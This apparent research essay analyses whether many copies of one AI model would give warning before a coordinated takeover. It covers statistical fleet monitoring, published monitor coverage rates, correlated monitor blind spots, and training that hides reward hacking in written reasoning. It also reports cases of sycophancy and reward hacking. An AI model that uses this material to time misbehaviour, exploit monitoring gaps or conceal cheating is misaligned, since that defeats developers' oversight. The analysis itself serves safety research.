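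Identical weights could help a copy predict what other copies would do, because it can work out what it would do in their place. But copies see different things. One that is repairing a database may have no access to the news and not know that a crisis has begun, so a public event can serve as a signal only for the copies that learn of it.

### Would no copy act early by mistake?

A copy's session may last only an hour, so it can't wait for a year as a human plotter might. For a fleet to wait, each new session has to decide not to act. The copies would need a strong and consistent disposition to wait, because even a tiny chance of acting early in each session adds up over many sessions.

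Take a million copies that run around the clock in one-hour sessions. They get through about 8.8 billion sessions in a year. If each session has an independent probability e of acting early, the chance of a full year without a single early attempt is roughly

exp(−8.8 billion × e).

For that chance to be even 50%, e must be below about one in 13 billion. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because most sessions offer no opportunity for serious misbehaviour. If one session in a million does, the copies need to slip less than once in about 13,000 opportunities. That is still hard for a model that chooses its words partly at random, though a strong disposition might achieve it. People would also have to notice a slip and recognise what it was. If a copy tries clumsily to duplicate its own weights, it may leave only an error message.

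Copies can also act early because they misjudge their chances. If a thousand different AI systems each estimate when an attempt would succeed, the most overconfident will move first and probably fail. A large and varied group is therefore likely to reveal its intentions through an early failure. Copies of one model are less varied and tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose that a million copies each guess when a joint attempt would start to succeed, and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten weeks. If the errors are independent, the most impatient copy will on average act about 49 weeks before the date that the typical copy has in mind. If 99% of the variance in the errors is common to all the copies, the lead shrinks to about five weeks. In general it is proportional to

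√(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variance that the copies have in common.

This supports Hubinger's claim that similarity removes some early, foolish attempts. It also suggests a possibility he gives less weight, which is that copies with shared errors may all be overconfident at once. They would then all act too soon, and their large, failed attempt would be a warning shot, though possibly a very destructive one.

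The copies in service also change over time. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warning shots looks weaker now, partly because developers keep changing model weights and partly because AI abilities are jagged (strong in some areas and weak in others). A model might be able to start a deceptive plan but too weak at some ordinary part of it to finish. Each new release could fail this way, unless developers have trained the visible mistakes away.

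### Selection for patience

Training away visible mistakes may make warnings rarer. Ajeya Cotra made this argument in 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks and rewards it according to how people rate the results. When Magma discovers that Alex earned a high reward by doing something bad, it changes that reward to a large penalty so that Alex learns not to do it again.

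Alex could learn from this never to do such things, or only to avoid them when people are likely to find out. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour in every case that Magma catches, so the penalties can't favour one over the other. In the cases that Magma misses, a model that cheats when it is safe gets more reward. Over many rounds of training, penalties remove impatient and careless cheating but leave the patient kind.

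Other simple precautions have a similar weakness. If Magma invents situations that tempt Alex to misbehave, Cotra expects Alex to get better at estimating whether it is in one. She thinks such measures would make Alex safe and honest in day-to-day situations, as far as Magma could tell, and would remove most ordinary problems, such as prejudiced remarks or the reckless deletion of a company's code. Magma would then feel justified in releasing hundreds of thousands or millions of copies.

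Christiano saw a related danger in rewarding systems that seem nice, because seeming nice then becomes the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain influence. Together, the two arguments leave a developer with a dilemma, because it can't ignore known misbehaviour, but each correction removes some of the evidence that would show whether the underlying problem is still there.

Cotra deliberately assumed that Magma takes only the most obvious precautions, which she says may not be realistic. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, she expects an AI takeover eventually if developers keep scaling up this way of training, even if they test for unintended behaviour and train it away. She doesn't think a takeover is inevitable, because people might become worried enough to change their methods.

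Training can't select for patience, though, until Magma has caught and punished some misbehaviour, so the argument implies an early period of visible failures followed by a period without them. In that later period, people can't tell whether the correction worked or the model has learned to hide. A developer can keep some ability to tell the difference by setting aside tests whose results it never uses in training. If misbehaviour falls on the tests used in training but stays the same on the others, the model has learned something narrower than honesty.

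### What each side counts as a warning shot

Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant a deployed model doing obvious harm in the real world because of the problem in question, so discovering deception in a laboratory wouldn't count. He compared the distinction to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

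Shah cared about whether an event could produce agreement among experts, and he thought a laboratory result could do so. In one well-known experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game collected points by going in circles instead of finishing the race, and Shah counted even this as a minor warning shot about badly chosen rewards. The commenter who had raised the mutiny example originally meant something that would wake up people who ignore ordinary evidence, such as a death or the loss of millions of dollars, but he later moved towards Shah's definition.

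Shah eventually gave odds for events of increasing severity. He assumed that ability would not jump suddenly, and that people would not have solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of such damage were doing a significant amount of work.

| Severity | Example | Shah's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove | 95% |
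| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries and fails to release a pandemic that would kill everyone | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, and Shah called the 20% little more than a refusal to rule the event out. But they show how much the two sides could agree on, because Shah's claim that small deceptions will be common is compatible with Hubinger's claim that no failed takeover will come before a successful one. They would still disagree about how much people could learn from an embezzling AI about an AI that is waiting to take control. The commenter thought that weak warnings would make people only moderately more cautious, while Shah expected a major increase in caution if people were not already being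 very careful.

The writer Gwern doubts that any event can settle the matter. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* describes a warning shot as "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because the harm is limited, one person can treat the event as proof of danger and another as a minor bug that has already been fixed. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. Sydney couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and each patch made the next incident harder to take seriously. Investigators of industrial accidents often find, similarly, that earlier near misses had led staff to think the danger was exaggerated.

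Gwern's point makes Shah's high odds less reassuring, because even if there is a 90% chance that an AI embezzles money, people may not draw the right lesson from it. But this problem is worst when people decide what an event means only after it has happened. A developer could state before a release which observations would make it suspend the fleet, such as a copy turning off its own monitoring. People might still argue about what the event proved, but they would already have agreed on how to respond.

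## How many copies acting alike show up in pooled records

Some signs a developer might name in advance, such as a copy turning off its own monitoring, are visible in a single copy's record. Others, such as a sudden rise in programs that look up stored test answers, appear only in totals. Fleet monitoring pools the records of many copies to find these patterns. The smallest pattern it can find depends on how often the detector is wrong and how much the totals vary for innocent reasons.

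### From session records to an alarm

For the coding model in the hospital example, fleet monitoring could work as follows:

1. The developer stores a record of each session, including the customer's request, the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran and the code it delivered.
2. A classifier, usually another AI model, reads each record and scores how likely it is that the copy stored test answers. Sessions that score above a chosen level get a flag.
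3. A program adds up the flags for each hour or day.
4. The program compares the total with a baseline, the record of how many flags normal operation produces.
5. If the total exceeds the baseline by more than a set margin, the program alerts a person, who reads some of the flagged sessions.

The baseline is necessary because the classifier misses some exploits and flags some honest work. A hundred flags in an hour are hard to interpret without knowing whether the usual number is ninety or three.

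How much of a copy's work goes into one record also matters, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequences of steps that copies take.

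### What developers monitor

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's system of the same name finds patterns across millions of pooled conversations without a person reading them. A model first summarises each conversation, for instance by naming the task. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm groups similar lists into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title. Analysts can then browse thousands of clusters arranged from broad to narrow.

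To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial transcripts with known topics, and Clio categorized them correctly 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Some of these attempts used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

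In these cases, people misused many copies in the same way, rather than the copies misbehaving by themselves. But the same method could also group the copies' own actions. It has the main strength and weakness of all pooling. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds patterns across many conversations but is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first monitored many training runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it extended the monitoring to all internal sessions in which the model uses tools. An AI monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the system can page people who can stop the work.

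The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 covers acts that appear to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen severity 4 ratings only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor.

A similar system now covers outside customers and can pause a conversation automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this. The system doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. In another, some requests arrive without an identifier, so the monitor can't join them into a trajectory.

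Most of this monitoring assesses one session at a time. It becomes fleet monitoring only when someone adds up the results, and what they can find depends on how they add them up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes totaling cybersecurity flags by account and looking more closely at any account that passes a threshold. This can catch a customer who misuses the model repeatedly, but it would miss an exploit that appears once in each of ten thousand accounts, which only a total across all accounts could reveal.

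Anthropic's coverage of its internal traffic varies widely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives these figures:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent software | Output only | All |
| Impactful actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
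| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers, who read them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since expanded this kind of after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

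Having the records doesn't guarantee a prompt alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for models that had reached the open internet. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Even so, Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

### The strength of the pooled signal

Let n be the number of sessions in some period and f the share of them that use the exploit. The classifier flags a share t of the exploiting sessions (its true-positive rate) and a share a of the others (its false-positive rate).

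With no exploit in use, the expected number of flags is na. If nf sessions use the exploit, each has a chance t of getting a flag instead of a, so the expected number rises by nf(t − a). Chance also moves the total. If sessions are independent, the number of false flags has a standard deviation, or typical distance from its average, of √(na(1 − a)). Dividing the rise by this gives the strength of the signal:

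z = f(t − a)√n / √(a(1 − a)).

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a million normal sessions produce 10,000 false flags, give or take about 100. The table shows what happens when some of the copies start using an exploit, with a true-positive rate of 50% and each copy running one session.

| Copies using the exploit | Share of the fleet | Extra flags | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.5 | 0.005 |
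| 100 | 0.01% | 49 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 490 | 4.9 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 24,500 | 246 |

Chance would produce a z of 4.9 or more in about one in two million periods, but a z above 0.5 in nearly a third of them. People who expect correlated behaviour to create warning are therefore right about their usual example, in which fifty thousand copies take the same shortcut in an afternoon. Catching the exploit is difficult when only a few hundred copies have it.

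The assumed error rates are plausible. Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged 31% of one cluster of worrying conversations that Tamkin and colleagues examined, and 60% of another. In the search that The Next Web describes, the first pass flagged 1.9% of all transcripts.

An alarm set at a z of 3 goes off when about 610 copies are exploiting. Suppose an exploit starts with 100 copies and doubles every 12 hours. It reaches 610 copies after about 31 hours, and people then have more than five days before half the fleet has it. If it doubled every 8.5 seconds, as the Slammer worm did, people would have about a minute and a half.

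With a larger fleet, the developer can detect a smaller change in the rate, but more copies will have used the exploit by the time this kind of alarm triggers. With 100 million sessions, the share needed to trigger it falls by a factor of ten, to 0.006%, but the number of copies rises from 610 to about 6,100.

Checking only a sample reduces the signal in proportion to the square root of the share checked. At Anthropic's 5% coverage, a z of 4.9 would fall to 1.1, and at 0.02% it would fall to 0.07. These figures are based on Anthropic's coverage but not its traffic or error rates.

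Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching more exploits. A classifier that caught every exploiting session would raise the 4.9 only to about 10, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 16. This is one reason to add a slower, more careful second stage, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. One was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1 and occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4.

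At that rate, the general-purpose classifier described above would reach a z-score of only 1.7 in a million sessions. A classifier built for this one trick, with the same true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, would reach about 18. But a developer can build such a classifier only once it knows about the trick. To look for unknown tricks, Williams and colleagues used an automated audit with a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 30 conversations in a million. They found that this audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

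Reading the flagged sessions can also reveal more than counting them, provided the reader can recognise the exploit. With 1,000 exploiting copies, about one flag in 21 is real, so someone who reads 50 at random will probably see two or three cases. With 100 exploiting copies, only one flag in 200 is real, and a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including one.

### Small changes that last

An exploit that is too rare to stand out on one day may stand out over a month. A standard way to detect it is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. The chart adds up small excesses across days instead of treating each day separately.

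Let zᵢ be the number of standard deviations by which day i's total exceeds the baseline. The program keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero, and updates it each day:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k).

The alarm goes off when the sum S passes a limit h. Subtracting a small allowance k from each day's excess keeps ordinary noise from building up, and resetting negative sums to zero stops a quiet month from hiding a later rise. With k at 0.25, daily excesses of 0.6, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.9 bring S to 0.35, 0, 0.85 and 1.5.

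Suppose 100 copies in a million use an exploit every day, which gives an average daily z of 0.5. With k at 0.25 and h at 8, the alarm comes after about 29 days on average, and false alarms come about once in two years. A single-day threshold of 3 would usually take much longer to detect a change this small.

CUSUM is less useful when an exploit spreads quickly. If 1,000 copies suddenly start using it, the sum typically passes 8 on the second day, while a single-day threshold would probably trigger an alarm on the first. A developer can run both, but neither would produce an early warning if 100 copies using the exploit could do irreversible harm within a week.

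### A few slightly odd copies among many

Another way to find a rare exploit is to use the classifier's scores instead of its flags, which treat a session barely over the threshold the same as one far above it. Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) covers the general problem of telling whether a large group contains a few slightly unusual members.

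Their method, called higher criticism, in effect applies the z formula at many thresholds. For each threshold, let p be the share of normal sessions that would score above it, and s the share of all sessions that actually do. Higher criticism takes the largest value of

(s − p)√n / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve, and that 100 exploiting copies in a million score on average 3.5 standard deviations above the normal mean. At the threshold that 1% of normal sessions pass, these copies give a z of only 0.9. At a stricter threshold, 4.5 standard deviations above the normal mean, a million normal sessions produce three or four flags and the exploiting copies add about 16, which gives a z of about 8.6. The developer can try many thresholds instead of guessing the right one in advance, but the alarm level then has to be higher to allow for the number tried.

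The theory also shows when detection is impossible. Write the number of unusual sessions as n^(1 − β) and the average amount by which they stand out, in standard deviations, as √(2r ln n). When n is very large, no test can reliably detect them if r is below

- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

Above this boundary, higher criticism works without knowing how many unusual sessions there are or how far they stand out. For a million sessions, the boundary comes to the following:

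| Exploiting sessions in a million | How far they must stand out on average |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 10 | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 1 | 5.3 standard deviations |

Simple totals can be enough to reveal weak signals if more than about √n sessions, here 1,000, are unusual. With fewer unusual sessions, each has to stand out more to be detected.

These limits assume infinitely many sessions, so they are optimistic for a real fleet with a million. The classifier in the main example flags 1% of normal sessions and half of exploiting ones, which corresponds to exploiting sessions scoring 2.3 standard deviations above normal ones on average. This is just over the boundary for detecting 100 exploiting sessions, but even the best threshold gives a z of only about 0.8. A developer would also need a very accurate baseline for the rarest scores, and real scores may not follow a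 bell curve.

The original theory of higher criticism assumes independent scores. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later work on strong dependence and correlated noise, which both matter for copies that share weights and serve customers in similar circumstances.

### When ordinary events move every copy

Honest copies also change their behaviour together, for instance when a popular testing tool breaks and thousands of them write strange workarounds. News of a security flaw may lead many worried programmers to ask questions about it at once. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged some harmless security-related programming questions, so a rush of these questions could raise the number of flags without any copy misbehaving.

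Let ρ be the correlation between the false flags of any two sessions. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, includes a contribution from every pair of sessions as well as from each session alone. This makes it

na(1 − a) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The bracketed term is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if sessions were independent, and z is divided by the square root of that ratio. With a million sessions and a correlation of just 0.0001, the ratio is about 101 and its square root about 10. This reduces z from 4.9 to about 0.5, which is too low to distinguish the thousand exploiting copies from noise.

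A correlation of 0.0001 would be impossible to notice between two sessions, but a million sessions contain about 500 billion pairs. With this correlation, the false-positive rate varies by about a tenth of a percentage point from day to day, staying between 0.9% and 1.1% on roughly two days in three. A classifier with a rate that steady would look very reliable, but it would take more than 6,000 exploiting copies to reach a z of 3, instead of 610.

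More data of the same kind won't solve this. As n grows, z levels off at

f(t − a) / √(ρa(1 − a)),

which is again about 0.5 in the example. Watching ten million sessions instead of one million makes almost no difference if the same events move them all. CUSUM can also be misled, because a month-long change in customers' work builds up in the running sum just as an exploit would.

OpenAI's data show this kind of drift. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made during deployment, such as updates to its models' instructions. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI also warns that both the traffic and its own processing drift over time.

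When many copies in a fleet use the same exploit, they produce a larger signal in pooled records than one copy could. But ordinary influences also affect many copies at once, which makes the baseline noisier than it would be with independent systems. Whether the exploit shows up depends on whether the developer can separate that signal from the noise.

### Comparing versions and looking for similar actions

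Comparing the fleet with another group of copies that faced the same events can help separate an exploit from those events. If a faulty testing tool confuses both an old model and a new one, flags rise for both, and subtracting one total from the other removes most of the effect. Suppose each group handles a million similar sessions and only the new model has the exploit. If the comparison removes all the shared variation, z rises from 0.5 to about 3.5, but it doesn't return to 4.9 because the second group adds its own random noise.

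The comparison has to be close, because z is about 2.8 if 1% of the variance from shared events remains, but about 1.4 if 10% remains. A staged rollout makes this easier, since old and new versions run at the same time and the developer can assign customers to them at random. However, if both versions have the exploit, subtraction removes the signal too. An older version or a different company's model can then be a better comparison, though it may differ in other ways.

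A developer can also give two models the same work. Williams and colleagues took past conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 past tasks from its employees' coding agents. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

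The difference is only 0.07 percentage points, but it stands out because serious flags are rare. Astra received milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, on 13.62% of the tasks. In a sample of this size, chance alone typically moves a rate that high by about 0.15 points, so a 0.07-point change in mild misbehaviour would have been indistinguishable from chance.

Replayed work is still an imperfect substitute for live monitoring. Before looking at measurements from GPT-5.4's real use, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, about a twentieth of the measured rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

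The other approach is to count flags separately for each kind of behaviour. Suppose the 10,000 ordinary false flags fall into 1,000 kinds of behaviour, with ten flags in each. If 100 copies use the same exploit and the classifier flags half of them, the total rises from 10,000 to about 10,050, which is too small a rise to notice. But if a system like Clio puts those 50 flagged sessions in one cluster, that cluster grows from 10 to 60, a rise of about 16 standard deviations. With so many clusters to check, the alarm threshold should be above 3 standard deviations, but 16 would exceed any reasonable threshold.

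Grouping is also less affected by drift in the number of false flags. If an ordinary event raises all false flags by 10%, each cluster of ten false flags grows to eleven. But a more specific event, such as many customers adopting a new tool at once, can create a large, harmless cluster, so a person still has to check what the sessions have in common. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's clusters alone, partly because they may include innocent users.

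Copies acting alike helps the monitor most when pooled records are clustered. If the same 100 copies each found a different trick, their flags would be scattered across many clusters and none would stand out. A shared trick is easier to find, provided that the classifier flags enough of its uses or the clustering also covers unflagged sessions.

### Many attempts against one monitor

Even a weak monitor is likely to catch at least one of many attempts by AI copies if its chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. For example, a monitor with a 1% chance of catching any one attempt would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of catching at least one in 500.

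That calculation is valid only if the misses are independent. Copies with the same weights may use the same trick and explain it in nearly the same words, and a classifier tends to score such records almost identically. If the monitor misses the first attempt, it may miss the other 499 too. In each row below, the monitor catches 1% of attempts on average, but the chance that it catches at least one varies widely.

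| How the monitor fails | Chance of at least one catch in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Each attempt has a separate 1% chance of being caught | 99.3% |
| There is a 10% chance that the monitor can recognise the exploit, and if so it catches one attempt in ten | 10% |
| There is a 1% chance that the monitor can recognise the exploit, and if so it catches every attempt | 1% |

In the last row, 500 attempts are no more likely to lead to detection than one. A monitor built on the same model as the copies may come close to this case, because it may share their blind spots. A second monitor helps only to the extent that it misses different exploits than the first.

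People can get around the classifier's mistakes by reading a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. If 500 sessions in a million use the exploit, a sample of 1,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance. These odds don't depend on the classifier, but a person who reads a session with the exploit may still take it for normal work.

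## Exploits that look normal across the whole fleet

Pooled records reveal an exploit only if it changes something the monitor measures. Much of a fleet can use an exploit without raising an alarm if the copies have used it since release, if it improves the scores the developer watches, or if training has removed the visible signs but left the behaviour. The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the copies, or the records may be spread over so many companies that none can see the pattern.

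### No earlier period to compare with

Suppose the coding model in the hospital example has stored test answers in 5% of its sessions since the day of its release. A classifier that flags half of these sessions and 1% of the others would produce 34,500 flags in a million sessions, instead of the 10,000 that honest copies would produce. The developer would easily notice a jump of that size from one day to the next, but it has no records from before the exploit, so it takes 34,500 as the baseline and sees no change on later days.

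Looking for unusual copies can make things worse. If 95% of copies store test answers whenever a test is hard, the honest copies are the unusual ones, so a program that flags outliers will send their work to reviewers.

Comparing the fleet with another company's model may not expose these exploits, because the two models may be more alike than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked at random. For a second group of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

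One pair in that second group, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Anyone who used one to check the other would have seen almost no disagreement on those questions.

The best remedy is to judge the copies against a fixed standard instead of against their own past or their peers. For the hospital model, that means running its programs on records the model has never seen, or having people review a random sample of sessions. This makes it easy to find an exploit that is too common to stand out. If 5% of sessions contain the exploit, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whereas an exploit in one session in a million would require a sample of about three million. But a reviewer who has only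 seen this model's programs may mistake a lookup table for the model's usual style.

### The exploit improves the score

An alarm triggered by falling scores won't go off when an exploit raises them. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of being honest or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

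OpenAI trains such updates partly by scoring the model's answers with reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

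Several checks came before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone. The company had to weigh two sets of good numbers against a vague unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

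OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29, about five days after the release began, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

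According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Many of them noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives.

The A/B test should have provided the small-scale phase. It exposed a few users to the flaw before everyone else, but it measured approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Suppose an update's worse advice lowers user satisfaction by two points and its flattery raises it by five, for a net gain of three. A test with a hundred times as many users would measure that gain ten times more precisely, and the developer would be even more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the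 update was an improvement.

The case also partly supports the view that copies acting alike create warning. One copy flattering one person would probably have looked like an odd conversation, but because every copy did it in the same week, users could compare their experiences with each other and with their memory of the previous version. This alarm came after the release and from outside the measures OpenAI had relied on. It also depended on the flattery being crude enough to annoy people. A subtler version that people enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

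A developer can protect itself by keeping some measures that training doesn't try to improve, as Zhao and colleagues did with their hidden tests. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. Sycophancy tests cover only an exploit OpenAI already knows about. Expert testers may notice an unfamiliar one, but this helps only if the company is willing to delay some good updates because a few people feel uneasy about them.

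### Training removes the sign and leaves the behaviour

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can often find an exploit there because the model describes it. A copy might write that it can't get the erasure rules working and will store the answers instead. If training penalises the model for writing this, it may learn to hide the cheating rather than stop, like Alex in Cotra's essay.

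Google measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

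In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning, not training in general, caused the wording to disappear.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end. The number that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from 888 to about 801, while the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that read the reasoning would have detected slightly fewer hacks even though the model was cheating more. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a much larger drop. The reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end of the run, so reading it had become less reliable but was still useful.

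Hiding a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), from the scoring process may not be enough to keep cheating visible there. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial environments where training penalised models only for admitting to a certain form of cheating in their final answers. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too.

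Anthropic has also had this problem. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that such accidents distort what people know about current models. Researchers may miss misbehaviour, or mistake it for an honest error because the model's written reasoning gives no hint of intent. A later model that learns from such reasoning may partly learn to leave things out too. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits how far the accidents undermine them.

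The patch cycle can have the same effect. A developer who retrains a model to avoid whatever a monitor flagged is training against the monitor, even if the scoring process never uses the model's reasoning.

Google saw the problem because it measured cheating in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. A developer can do the same for a fleet by checking whether the delivered code contains stored answers, whatever the copy wrote about the code. It can also keep a second monitor out of training, for the same reason it would hold back some tests.

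### The monitor makes the same mistakes

A monitor that is itself a language model may share the copies' blind spots and accept a lookup table as a way to write a program.

Researchers have studied this mainly by having language models mark each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. Markers therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but become worse at catching those that remain in each other's work.

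Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers from 39 others to questions with known solutions. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Meta model, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy.

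Adding more monitors could help a lot or very little, depending on whether they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025) show this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases.

Tests of language models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts to nine models from seven families. Each question had answers from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. He then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

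k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, which made nine judges worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all the judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for independent judges with the same accuracy. A developer whose nine monitors all approve a session should therefore be much less reassured than if the monitors were independent.

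The amount of overlap varies with the task and the models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduced the overlap somewhat but left most of it.

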